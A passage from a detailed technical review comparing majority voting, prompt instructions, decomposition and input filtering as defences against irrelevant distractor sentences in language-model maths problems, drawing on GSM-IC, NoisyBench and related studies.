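| Zero-shot chain of thought | 44.0 | 76.0 | 29.0 | 64.3 | 15.0 | 11.7 |

The 4,000 altered problems come from only 100 originals, so they carry less information than 4,000 independent problems would. But even if they counted as 100 independent observations, the chain-of-thought gain would be almost three times its standard error, and the gains with the other prompts are at least as large.

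Voting also helps on clean problems, so only part of each gain comes from greater robustness. With the zero-shot prompt, voting raised accuracy by 35.3 points on the altered problems and by 32 on the clean ones. The drop in accuracy from clean to altered problems therefore shrank by only 3.3 points, equivalent to about three clean problems, which is too few to support any conclusion. Wang and colleagues had already seen a similar effect without distractors, when voting over 40 samples with a zero-shot prompt raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.0% to 69.2%.

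For the other prompts, most of the gain from voting did reduce the drop. With the chain-of-thought prompt, voting raised accuracy by 15.7 points on problems with irrelevant sentences but by only one point on clean problems, so the drop shrank by 14.7 points. For least-to-most, the drop shrank by 10.9 points out of a gain of 15.9, and for the program prompt, by 12.2 out of 20.2.

These figures do not show that voting counters distraction specifically. With the chain-of-thought prompt, the model already solved 95 of the 100 clean problems, so voting could add at most five points there. If distractors cause occasional errors on problems that the model can otherwise solve, a method that removes errors of any kind will raise accuracy mainly on the altered problems. This is consistent with the case in which a distractor makes the correct answer less probable, but it remains the most probable answer.

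Normalised accuracy ranks the prompts differently. The zero-shot prompt gained most from voting, rising from 65.9% to 84.6%. Chain of thought rose from 76.2% to 91.8%, the program prompt from 65.5% to 82.0%, and least-to-most from 82.4% to 94.3%. But the ratio improves whenever clean accuracy rises, even if the model loses as many points to distractors as before. If voting had left the zero-shot drop at 15 points, normalised accuracy would still have reached 61/76, or 80.3%. The accuracy drop is therefore the better measure of how much voting helped against distractors in the zero-shot case.

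### Problems solved in every version

Macro accuracy was much lower. If errors on different versions were independent and equally likely, a method with micro accuracy a would solve all 40 versions of a problem with probability a^40. For the voted chain-of-thought answers that is 0.881^40, or about 0.6%. The observed scores were far higher than this calculation predicts, except with the zero-shot prompt, where both are close to zero:

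| Prompt | Macro accuracy, greedy | Macro accuracy, vote | Vote, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 6 | 30 | 0.6 |
| Least-to-most | 18 | 45 | 6.5 |
| Program | 5 | 13 | below 0.01 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 1 | 1 | below 0.01 |

The failures cluster on certain problems. With the chain-of-thought prompt, the vote was wrong on about 476 of the 4,000 versions. These came from 70 of the original problems, with about seven wrong versions out of 40 for each. With least-to-most, the vote was wrong on about 264 versions from 55 problems, or about five per problem. On average, the vote still got most versions of an affected problem right, and whether it failed depended on which sentence the researchers had added.

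Repeated templates could produce all of this clustering even if no problem were more fragile than another, although some problems probably are. The 40 versions of a problem come from only eight templates, so each template appears about five times with different names and numbers. If the template alone determined whether the vote failed, and templates failed independently, macro accuracy would be 0.881^8, or 36%, for chain of thought and 0.934^8, or 58%, for least-to-most. The observed 30% and 45% are somewhat lower, which suggests that names and numbers matter too.

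The paper's figures for the voted chain-of-thought answers are slightly inconsistent. The macro accuracies are 29.0% on two-step problems and 28.3% on longer ones, which cannot average to the overall 30%. The micro accuracies by number of steps imply an overall score closer to 88.6% than to the reported 88.1%. Neither discrepancy is large enough to affect the comparison with greedy decoding.

In almost all of the failed votes, the correct answer was among the samples. At least one of the 20 samples was correct (recall at 20) on 99.7% of the altered problems with either the chain-of-thought or the least-to-most prompt, and on 96.5% with the zero-shot prompt. The chain-of-thought vote was wrong on 11.9% of the problems, but only 0.3% had no correct sample. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that a better algorithm could recover more correct answers from a few samples.

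How much more depends on how often the correct answer came up in the failed votes, and the researchers report no vote counts that would show whether it lost narrowly or by a lot.

### Weaknesses of the design

Voting differs from greedy decoding in two ways, since it samples several answers and then counts them. A fairer baseline would be the average accuracy of single samples, which the researchers could have calculated from the 20 answers they already had. If single samples were less accurate than greedy answers at this temperature, counting improved accuracy by more than the table suggests, and by less if they were more accurate.

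The net gain can also hide problems on which voting replaced a correct greedy answer with a wrong one. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) measures such reversals in small models on mathematical tasks, though it does not focus on distractors. These reversals occurred on between 3% and 10.5% of prompts, and in one case voting lowered overall accuracy. Shi and colleagues report only net scores, so readers cannot tell how many reversals occurred alongside the 15.7-point gain.

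The problems were also easy for the model. With the same chain-of-thought prompt, it solved 95% of the 100 clean problems but only 60.3% of the GSM8K development set. Choosing easy problems leaves out many on which the model's most probable answer is wrong even without a distractor, and voting does harm on those problems. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), a vote over 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on most of the graduate-level science questions given to two families of small models.

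Choosing problems that prompts had already solved may also have inflated the drop in greedy accuracy. If a prompt solved some of the 100 problems by luck, its accuracy would fall after any change to the wording, even a harmless one. The experiment has no control set of neutral rewordings to measure that effect. Voted answers depend less on luck, so the selection could explain part of the apparent improvement in robustness.

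Each altered problem contains only one distractor, a short template sentence. With greedy decoding and the chain-of-thought prompt, accuracy was 80.7% when the distractor was off-topic but 63.1% when it was on the topic of the problem. Distractors that used names from the problem lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 68.3%, and those that used numbers of similar size lowered it from 74.6% to 70.2%. The paper gives no such breakdown for voting, so the 88.1% accuracy with voting could reflect a large improvement on the milder distractors and a smaller one on those that lower accuracy most.

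The experiment only tested votes over 20 samples, so it cannot show how well voting would have worked with fewer or more. The researchers also tried an instruction to ignore irrelevant information, but they did not combine it with voting.

### Later tests of voting

Song and Tavanapong (2024), in *How Much Do Prompting Methods Help LLMs on Quantitative Reasoning*, later compared self-consistency directly with other prompting methods. They took 300 problems from each of four public datasets and added one irrelevant sentence to each problem. Some of the added sentences were unrelated to the problem, while others copied the structure of one of its sentences. For example, to a problem about Claire, who makes a three-egg omelette every morning, they added that Scott makes a 23-egg omelette every morning. They tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, Google's PaLM 2 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama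 3, and also ran the methods on a set derived from GSM-IC.

The irrelevant sentences lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's chain-of-thought accuracy by an average of 14.4 points. Song and Tavanapong also tried a prompt that first asks the model to pick out the irrelevant sentences and then passes them on as a hint. This limited the loss to about 1.9 points. The prompt was more accurate on the altered problems than the methods that use self-consistency, but that comparison does not show whether voting reduces the accuracy drop. On clean GSM8K problems, the prompt was 3 to 10 points worse than the other methods.

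Other researchers who built on GSM-IC have mostly studied remedies other than voting. Wu, Shen and Jiang (2024), in *Instructing Large Language Models to Identify and Ignore Irrelevant Conditions*, dismiss self-consistency as expensive and "still confused by the irrelevant conditions", but do not include it among their eight baselines. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Large Language Models*, took 500 GSM8K problems and wrote distractors with a closer logical connection to them. Chain-of-thought accuracy with a GPT-3.5 model fell from 77.8% to 55.2%. They compared five prompting methods on this harder set, none of which used voting. *Cutting Through the Noise* reports an average relative loss of about 26% from irrelevant variables and tests fine-tuning as the remedy.

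*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addressed one limit of GSM-IC by adding up to 15 distractors to each problem. It builds the problems in its test set, GSM-DC, from a graph of quantities, so a program can check every step of a solution. On five-step problems, the share of Grok-3-Beta's solutions with every step correct fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with 15. For GPT-4.1, it fell from 26% to 2%.

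These falls are weak evidence about voting, because voting counts only final answers. Yang and colleagues found that final-answer accuracy stayed relatively high. They used arithmetic modulo 5, which keeps only the remainder after division by five, so there are five possible answers and a faulty chain can reach the right one by chance. The remedy they tested at inference time was a search over partial solutions, in which a second model scores each step. It raised the step-by-step accuracy of a small fine-tuned model by up to 6.3 points on problems longer than those it was trained on.

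Tasks with long documents, where much of the text is irrelevant to a given question, provide a less direct test. *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems* (2024) finds no consistent gains from sampling several answers, even with the larger models. It applies majority voting only to QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. For the other tasks, a model chooses the most consistent response instead. The study also doesn't test the same documents with the irrelevant text removed, so it cannot isolate the effect of that text on the vote.

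Some experiments have come close to testing majority voting directly, but without counting votes. For NoisyBench, Lee and colleagues generated five answers to each question with and without hard negatives, but they compared the answers by length. On tasks whose answers a program can compare, they could have taken a vote over those five answers without further sampling.

### Recent models on GSM-IC

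GSM-IC became less useful as a test as models improved, though researchers disagree about how soon. Jiang and colleagues describe it as ineffective against the GPT-3.5 series. Yet Shi and colleagues tested text-davinci-003, an early GPT-3.5 model, without voting, and irrelevant sentences lowered its accuracy from 80.0% to 68.4% with the chain-of-thought prompt and from 81.0% to 76.3% with least-to-most. Wu and colleagues' results imply that the later GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 84.3% and 83.0% of two GSM-IC subsets with an established chain-of-thought prompt. With their own method, the model solved 96.0% and 94.1%, so it was capable of higher scores than the established prompt produced.

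In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, on the GSM-IC problems that should be hardest. In these problems, the distractors are on topic, with overlapping names and numbers of similar size. All three models maintained high accuracy however much reasoning the researchers requested, and they used fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens per problem. Some of these models lost accuracy on the researchers' own counting tasks, which have more elaborate distractors.

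Gema and colleagues designed the test to measure the effect of reasoning length, so it doesn't show how much accuracy drops relative to matched clean problems. Training data might also have contributed to the high scores, because GSM8K and GSM-IC have been public for years. Either way, voting would have few errors to correct if the 2023 experiment were repeated with such models. A useful repeat would need distractors that still mislead recent models, like those in NoisyBench or Akimitsu's economics exam.

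The gains of 2023 may also not carry over to those harder distractors. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compares single answers with votes over five on questions from the American law school admission test, without added distractors. On a test of 77 questions, voting raised the scores of six strong models by between 0 and 2.6 points. When these models were wrong, they usually gave the same wrong answer all five times. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's answers and turned no correct answers into wrong ones. Voting can help such models against distractors only if the distractors make their answers vary, and in Akimitsu's exam the red herring made the answers of reasoning models only slightly more variable.

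## Voting compared with prompts that tell the model to ignore irrelevant text

Majority voting leaves the prompt unchanged and outvotes some of the resulting errors. A developer can instead change the prompt so that the model makes fewer errors. Researchers have tried four main ways to do this: telling the model that it may ignore irrelevant information, showing it a worked example that contains a distractor, getting it to split the problem into smaller questions, and getting it to rewrite the input before it answers. The first three need no extra calls to the model, whereas a vote over 20 samples needs 19 extra calls.

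### Changing the distribution before sampling

With enough samples, a vote returns the answer that is already most probable under p(a | x), where x is the prompt with its distractor. Adding an instruction to ignore irrelevant text changes the prompt to x′, so the model samples from p(a | x′) instead, and the most probable answer may be different.

Suppose a distractor leaves the correct answer with a probability of 0.4 and a single rival with 0.6, and an instruction to ignore irrelevant text swaps the two. The accuracy of a single sample rises from 0.4 to 0.6, while that of a majority vote over 21 samples rises from 0.17 to 0.83. If the instruction instead raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.9 to 0.95 on an easier problem, a single sample gains five points but the vote gains almost nothing, because it was already right more than 99.9% of the time. Voting also magnifies the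 harm from an instruction that lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.4, since the vote's accuracy then falls from 0.83 to 0.17.

Rewriting takes two stages. The model first produces a shorter version x′ of the prompt, then answers from x′ alone. Since the first stage is itself a random draw, the overall probability of answer a is

Σ r(x′ | x) × p(a | x′), summed over all possible rewrites x′,

where r(x′ | x) is the probability that the model produces that rewrite. The method helps if the likely rewrites omit the distractor and keep everything that the question needs.

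### The instruction to ignore irrelevant information

Shi and colleagues put a short task description at the top of the prompt, followed by the instruction "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." With the chain-of-thought prompt, the instruction raised micro accuracy on GSM-IC from 72.4% to 77.8%. The task description alone made no significant difference, so the gain came from the instruction. Accuracy rose in all nine comparisons of prompts with and without the instruction, across two models, by 0.4 to 5.4 points.

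The instruction did little harm on problems without irrelevant text. Chain-of-thought accuracy on the GSM8K development set was 60.3% without the instruction and 58.8% with it. On SVAMP, another set of school maths problems, it was 77.6% without and 78.7% with. The instruction also raised scores by 1.0 to 2.6 points on questions about reports of American football games, which naturally contain details that a given question doesn't need.

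Results on other models are mixed. Wu and colleagues found that, on text-davinci-003, a prompt containing a similar sentence gave accuracy 11.7 points higher than the usual "Let's think step by step" on two-step GSM-IC problems, but only 1.8 points higher on longer ones. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, found no consistent improvement on GSM-IC with Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat.

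Jiang and colleagues tested the instruction to ignore irrelevant text on their own, harder distractors, using four prompting methods on two GPT-3.5 models. The instruction lowered accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons, by 1.6 to 11.6 points. They suspect that a model told to ignore things, without first analysing what is irrelevant, also ignores related facts that it needs. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits with their distractors being harder to tell apart from the rest of the problem.

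### A worked example with a distractor

In the worked example in the GSM-IC prompts, Elsa has five apples, Anna has two more than Elsa, and the task is to find how many they have together. An altered version adds that Liz has four peaches, but the solution doesn't mention her. Using the altered version raised chain-of-thought accuracy from 72.4% to 76.8%, about as much as the instruction to ignore irrelevant text did.

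Accuracy improved mostly on distractors related to the problem's topic, rising from 63.1% to 70.2%, compared with a rise from 80.7% to 82.7% on off-topic distractors. The sentence about Liz's peaches is also close to the topic, so the model may have learned to disregard that kind of sentence in particular. This explanation is doubtful, however, because off-topic distractors showed the larger gain with least-to-most prompting.

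Shi and colleagues also compared a prompt containing one two-step worked example with a prompt containing four examples, some with longer solutions. The longer prompt raised accuracy on the GSM8K development set from 60.3% to 66.3%, and on two-step altered problems from 73.6% to 78.0%. On altered problems with more than two steps, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.4%, and from 76.0% to 70.6% when both prompts included the instruction. Shi and colleagues attributed these drops to overfitting to the examples. A developer who chose between the two prompts by their accuracy on unaltered problems would have picked the one that was less robust on harder problems.

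Worked examples that contain distractors may not help against harder distractors. Jiang and colleagues drew six of their ten worked examples from GSM-IC, but with chain-of-thought prompting, two GPT-3.5 models scored 22.6 and 29.1 points lower on the problems the team had altered than on the clean versions.

### Least-to-most decomposition

Least-to-most prompting splits a problem into smaller questions, so a distractor that is irrelevant to all of them should not enter the calculation. On GSM-IC, the method scored five points higher than chain of thought. Nearly all of that advantage came from problems with more than two steps, where least-to-most prompting scored 81.5% and chain of thought scored 70.8%. On two-step problems, least-to-most prompting scored 74.9% and chain of thought 73.5%.

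The method fails when the list of questions includes information from the distractor. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, and the question is how much she will spend on soap in a year. The distractor is an added sentence about her neighbour, who buys shampoo every ten months. The first question in the model's output was how much Maria spends on soap every ten months, and its final answer was $960 instead of $48.

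Results on text-davinci-003 were also mixed. Least-to-most prompting had higher micro accuracy than chain of thought (76.3% against 68.4%), but it solved every version of only 5% of the original problems, against 9% for chain of thought. Distractors that used names from the problem caused many of these failures.

### The gain per call on GSM-IC

All of these prompts can be compared with the vote over 20 samples on the same model and the same 4,000 altered problems:

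| Prompt | Micro accuracy | Macro accuracy | Calls per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 72.4 | 6 | 1 |
| With the instruction | 77.8 | 15 | 1 |
| With a distractor in the worked example | 76.8 | 14 | 1 |
| With both | 78.1 | 17 | 1 |
| Least-to-most | 77.5 | 18 | 1 |
| Least-to-most with both | 82.8 | 28 | 1 |
| Chain of thought with voting | 88.1 | 30 | 20 |
| Least-to-most with voting | 93.4 | 45 | 20 |

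There are only 100 original problems, so the gaps in score between the instruction, the altered example and least-to-most prompting are too small to rank the three. The gains from the instruction and the altered example also overlap a good deal. Together they add 5.7 points to the chain-of-thought score, compared with 5.4 for the instruction alone.

Voting gives the largest gain of any single change, 15.7 points, but it requires 19 more calls, so each extra call adds about 0.8 points on average. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant text adds 5.4 points and requires only one more sentence in the prompt.

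The samples do not contribute equally to that average. The second adds nothing on average, because when two samples disagree, choosing between them at random is no better than drawing one. If the correct answer is much more likely than any other, most of the gain should come from the next few samples, although the 20-sample votes on GSM-IC are not enough to confirm this.

The best single-call prompt, least-to-most with the instruction and the altered example, gains 10.4 points in micro accuracy over plain chain of thought, two-thirds of what voting gains. In macro accuracy it gains 22 points, compared with 24 for voting. On this model, then, it made sense to improve the prompt before drawing more samples.

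The zero-shot prompt is the exception, because the instruction added only 1.5 points to its score while voting added 35.3. The model solved only 44% of the clean problems with this prompt, so many of its errors were not caused by distractors, and telling it to ignore irrelevant text could not correct them.

### Rewriting the input first

Weston and Sukhbaatar's method, System 2 Attention, has the model remove the distractor before answering. The model first writes out the related and useful part of the input and restates the question, then answers from that text alone. The name comes from a distinction in psychology between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Weston and Sukhbaatar compare System 1 to a language model's attention mechanism, which weights the different parts of the prompt as the model computes each token and tends to give irrelevant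 parts some weight.

In one example, Megan has five pieces of candy, Mary has three times as many, and Mary then adds ten more, so she has 25. The problem also includes the irrelevant statement that Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. Llama-2-70B-chat used the 1,000 in an equation and answered 328. When it rewrote the problem first, it left out the sentence about Max and answered 25.

On GSM-IC problems with on-topic distractors, rewriting raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3%. With distractors drawn at random from the set, rewriting added about 12 points. Weston and Sukhbaatar ran every condition three times at a temperature of 0.6 and averaged the scores. They therefore had enough samples for a small vote but didn't report one.

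Jiang and colleagues found a reason to expect filtering to work. When they asked a GPT-3.5 model whether a problem contained irrelevant information, it picked out the right sentence about 75% of the time. They then looked at 538 problems that the model solved with chain of thought but got wrong after they added a distractor. In 378 of these (70%), the model could identify the distractor when asked, but had not ignored it when solving the problem.

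Jiang and colleagues' method, analysis-to-filtration prompting, therefore separates the two tasks. The model first judges whether each clause of the problem is irrelevant and gives its reasons. It is then prompted to rewrite the problem without the flagged clauses, and it solves the new version. With chain of thought, this raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on the altered problems from 50.2% to 74.9%, close to the 79.3% it scored on the clean ones. A version of the same model with a longer context window improved less, from 55.2% to 64.8%, and scored 77.8% on the clean problems. They didn't compare the method with voting.

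Among these studies, only that of Wu and colleagues does. Their method, I3C (for "identify and ignore irrelevant conditions"), has three steps:

1. A small language model converts each statement in the problem into a vector. The method flags a statement if its vector has a low average similarity to those of the other statements, or a low similarity to that of the question.
2. The main model checks each flagged statement and says whether it is relevant.
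3. The main model solves the original problem with these verdicts placed in front of it, along with an instruction to ignore the irrelevant statements.

The second step matters because the first makes mistakes. In Wu and colleagues' example, Steve is 5 feet 6 inches tall and grows six inches, Mary is 5 feet tall, and the question asks for Steve's height in inches. The similarity test correctly flags the sentence about Mary, but it also wrongly flags the one about Steve growing.

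Wu and colleagues compared I3C with a vote over ten samples, using the same chain-of-thought prompt for both. They describe the two methods' accuracy as nearly identical across eight sets of maths problems. I3C used fewer tokens and took between a quarter and a half as long as the vote. It needs one call for each flagged statement and one to solve the problem, so a short problem takes far fewer than ten calls.

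This is the most direct evidence that a targeted prompt can match a vote with fewer model calls, but it is limited. Only two of the eight datasets have a distractor in every problem, and on the others a vote also corrects ordinary mistakes. The problems are also short, and on a prompt with hundreds of statements the method could flag so many that a ten-sample vote would need fewer calls.

### The risk of deleting needed information

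Voting never removes anything from the prompt, but a filter can delete a fact that the question depends on. Wu and colleagues compared deleting the statements that the model judged irrelevant with leaving them in and telling the model to ignore them. With neither defence, GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 87.0% of the two-step GSM-IC problems and 82.0% of the longer ones. Deleting the statements raised the scores to 89.2% and 84.8%, while telling the model to ignore them raised the scores to 92.7% and 88.6%. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two methods to useful statements that the model had wrongly judged irrelevant. The model can still use such statements if they remain in the prompt.

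Weston and Sukhbaatar found the opposite on a different task. They added a user's opinion, such as a guess at the answer, to factual questions. Accuracy was 62.8% with the opinion in the prompt, 80.3% when the model saw only a rewritten version of the prompt, and 74.5% when it saw both the original and the rewritten version.

The two results are compatible if the best choice depends on how much harm a mistaken deletion would do. Deleting a quantity from a maths problem usually makes the answer wrong, whereas a short factual question can be answered without the user's guess. A wrong guess is also more like false information than like a distractor, so leaving it in does more harm. The studies also used different models, and neither tested both tasks.

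How often a filter deletes something useful depends on the input. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the model flagged the right sentence in 78.9% of the altered problems, found nothing irrelevant in 18.9%, and flagged something else in 2.2%. Each of these problems contained exactly one distractor, so the 2.2% may not hold for clean problems, where every flag is a mistake. The comparison leaves out the filter's accuracy on clean problems, where it could only do harm or make no difference. Song and Tavanapong's hint prompt, for example, did worse than other methods on clean problems.

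How much a filter helps depends on how common distractors are. If a filter raises accuracy by 25 points on prompts with distractors and lowers it by five on prompts without them, it improves overall accuracy only when more than one prompt in six contains a distractor. Voting has no such threshold on problems where the correct answer is the most probable one, and in the GSM-IC experiment it also raised accuracy on problems without distractors.

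Rewriting takes more computation when the model has more text to copy. Weston and Sukhbaatar also noticed that weaker models sometimes copy badly, for example by cutting off the end of a long poem. They suggested having the model list only the parts to remove, but did not test this.

### Prompting and training in more recent studies

The remedies tested on NoisyBench are closer to current practice, but they did not include voting. Lee and colleagues tried prompting, three methods of context engineering and several kinds of training. For prompting, they used Corpus-in-Context prompting, a format meant to help a model find and use information in a large collection of text within the prompt. This differs from the instruction in the GSM-IC experiment.

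Their supervised fine-tuning trained the models on example answers, some of them to questions with distractors. They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and another model scores them. One version rewarded only a correct final answer. The other added a reward for citing the useful passage: the model copies or paraphrases the helpful information between two markers in its reasoning, and a judge model checks it against a reference. The table gives the average scores, which are harmonic means as before:

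| Model and distractor | No defence | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Answer reward | Answer and passage reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, random documents | 35.7 | 34.8 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, random chats | 34.8 | 32.6 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard negatives | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, random documents | 45.5 | 45.6 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, random chats | 49.4 | 48.6 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
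| Qwen3-30B-A3B, hard negatives | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, random documents | 11.6 | 12.0 | 8.9 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, random chats | 23.0 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, hard negatives | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |

The first figure in the last column differs from the published one. Lee and colleagues report 55.5, a gain of 55%, but the harmonic mean of the eleven scores in that row is 44.6, a gain of 25%.

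Prompting raised or lowered the Qwen3 averages by at most 2.2 points. Its effect on the weaker DeepSeek model was erratic. With hard negatives, the average more than doubled, but much of that increase comes from one tool-use score that rose from 0.8 to 3.5. The arithmetic mean rose from 26.8 to 33.2. With random chats, the same prompt lowered the arithmetic mean from 37.2 to 34.0.

The context-engineering methods use a language model to refine the prompt over several rounds, keep notes in an external memory, or build up working guidelines. None of them noticeably improved robustness. Lee and colleagues report that these methods often removed only part of the irrelevant text and sometimes discarded information the task needed, a risk that Wu and colleagues also measured on short maths problems. The model doing the filtering also reads the distractors, so they can mislead it too.

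Fine-tuning lowered the average in eight of the nine rows, and Lee and colleagues attribute this to the models losing earlier abilities. The passage reward gave the best result in every row, although for the largest model its advantage over no defence was only 1.1 to 2.8 points. It trains the model to do something like the first stage of System 2 Attention within its own reasoning, with the full prompt still available. The method requires access to the model's weights and a set of training questions whose useful passages are known, so most people who use a model through an API cannot use it.

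Instructions did even less against distractors written to defeat the model. *Breaking Focus* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to add misleading but irrelevant context to multiple-choice questions, and searched for additions that made a target model fail. A prompt telling the model to focus on the key parts of these questions changed accuracy by between −1.3 and +2.6 points across seven models. Training three small models on pairs of right and wrong answers, from a set of about 1,200 with some held back for testing, raised accuracy much more. Phi-3.5-mini rose from 19.5% to 68.0%, and the other two gained 17.5 and 22.8 points. The training and test questions came from the same search, so the gains may be smaller on other kinds of distractor.

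Voting would probably also do badly on these questions. The search counted an addition as successful only if every sampled answer from the target model was wrong, so a vote over those samples could not have returned the correct answer. But the researchers sampled at a temperature close to zero, so the samples would have varied little, and a higher temperature might have produced some correct answers.

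### Combining a prompt with a vote

Combining the prompt with voting should improve accuracy over voting alone when the prompt makes the correct answer the most probable one on problems where a wrong answer used to be. If the prompt only raises the probability of correct answers that were already the most probable, it should add little, because voting alone would have removed most of those errors.

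The GSM-IC results for least-to-most prompting suggest that both defences can contribute. On the altered problems, least-to-most was 5.1 points more accurate than chain of thought without voting and 5.3 points more accurate with voting, so voting did not remove its advantage. Part of that advantage was a general improvement, since least-to-most also led by three points on the clean problems when both prompts used voting. With voting, accuracy fell by 5.6 points between the clean and altered problems for least-to-most and by 7.9 points for chain of thought, a modest difference on a test with 100 original problems.

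Shi and colleagues did not report results for voting combined with either the instruction or the altered worked example. The instruction could add at most 11.9 points to the voted chain-of-thought score, and including it in all 20 calls takes almost no extra compute. But it lowered accuracy on Jiang and colleagues' harder distractors, and voting could magnify such a loss. Even a prompt that raises single-answer accuracy may not raise the voted score, because the gain may come from problems that the vote already gets right. A developer who plans to use voting should therefore compare the prompts while using voting, on inputs with realistic distractors.

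Combining filtering with voting raises a further problem if the model rewrites the prompt once and draws all its samples from that version, because every sample then lacks whatever the rewrite deleted. If one rewrite in five omits a fact the question needs, a single rewrite leaves a 20% chance that all 21 samples lack it. With a new rewrite for each sample, about 80% of the samples have the fact and can outvote the rest, but this takes 20 more rewriting calls. If the model omits the same fact nearly every time, new rewrites don't help, and telling the model which statements to ignore is safer than deleting them.

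## Wrong answers that the samples share

If a model's most probable answer is wrong, taking more samples only makes the vote more likely to return it. How often voting fails this way depends on how often samples are wrong and how often the wrong ones match.

The most detailed measurements of shared errors date from 2026, but they use ordinary benchmark questions with no irrelevant text added. The evidence on questions with irrelevant text is older and less direct.

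### The collision index

Althoubi measures agreement among wrong answers with the collision index, which is the probability that two wrong samples drawn at random from the same problem give the same answer. If a problem has n wrong samples, and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, then

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)], summed over all the wrong answers a.

The numerator counts the ordered pairs of wrong samples that match, and the denominator counts all ordered pairs of wrong samples. In the earlier example with ten answers to the altered age problem, four samples gave the correct answer, 24. The six wrong ones gave 26 three times, 12 twice and 32 once, so the index is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (6 × 5) = 8/30, or 0.27. Other ways of splitting the six wrong samples would give these results:

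| Split of the six wrong samples | Collision index | Vote against four correct samples |
|---|---|---|
| All different | 0 | Correct |
| 3, 2 and 1 | 0.27 | Correct |
| 3 and 3 | 0.40 | Correct |
| 4 and 2 | 0.47 | Tied |
| 5 and 1 | 0.67 | Wrong |
| All the same | 1 | Wrong |

The index excludes the correct samples, so a high value doesn't always mean that the vote fails. If eight of ten samples give the correct answer, 24, and the other two both give 26, the index is 1 but the vote still returns 24.

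### The same model with and without reasoning

Althoubi used the index to test whether reasoning makes a model's errors more alike. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can answer with or without a chain of reasoning, using the same weights in both modes. Comparing the two modes therefore avoids the differences in size and training data that complicate comparisons between models.

The 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions answered 1,171 problems, eight times in each mode, at a temperature of 0.6. The problems came from five benchmarks. MATH-500, AIME and AMC are sets of competition mathematics with open-ended answers, GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and MMLU-Pro has ten options per question. The table gives the average index over the problems with at least two wrong samples:

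| Benchmark | 8B, no reasoning | 8B, reasoning | 32B, no reasoning | 32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

Wrong answers matched each other more often when the models reasoned, in all ten comparisons. The index is higher on the multiple-choice tests partly because those tests offer few wrong answers. But if wrong samples were spread evenly across the wrong options, the index would be 0.33 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.11 on MMLU-Pro. Even without reasoning, the models clearly favoured particular wrong options.

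If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that all ten would show an increase would be about one in a thousand. The comparisons are not fully independent, because two closely related models answered the same problems. Only six of the ten differences have 95% intervals that exclude zero. The largest difference, for the 32B model on AMC, is based on only the seven problems that had two or more wrong samples in both modes.

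Reasoning also changes which problems count towards the average. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave at least two wrong answers to 117 problems without reasoning but to only 25 with it, and those 25 are presumably harder. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems with at least two wrong samples in both modes. For the 8B model on MATH-500, 21 problems qualified, and the index rose from 0.374 without reasoning to 0.457 with it, a smaller increase than in the table. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had at least ten such problems, so the choice of problems cannot explain the whole effect.

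Althoubi also counts distinct answers. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave 522 without reasoning and 339 with it. This is weaker evidence of shared errors, because a model that makes fewer mistakes usually gives fewer distinct answers even if its mistakes are just as varied.

### Fewer errors, but more alike

If reasoning makes errors more alike, voting should help reasoning models less, and at first sight it seems to. Althoubi compared a reasoning group, made up of the two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and two Olmo-3 reasoning models, with a non-reasoning group, made up of the same Qwen3 models with reasoning off and two Gemma-3 models. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 percentage points in the reasoning group and 3.5 points in the non-reasoning group.

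This comparison is misleading because the reasoning group had less room to improve. A single sample was already correct 95–96% of the time with reasoning, compared with 84–90% without. Althoubi therefore divided each gain by the headroom, which is the accuracy that a single sample leaves to be gained:

(accuracy of the vote − accuracy of one sample) / (1 − accuracy of one sample).

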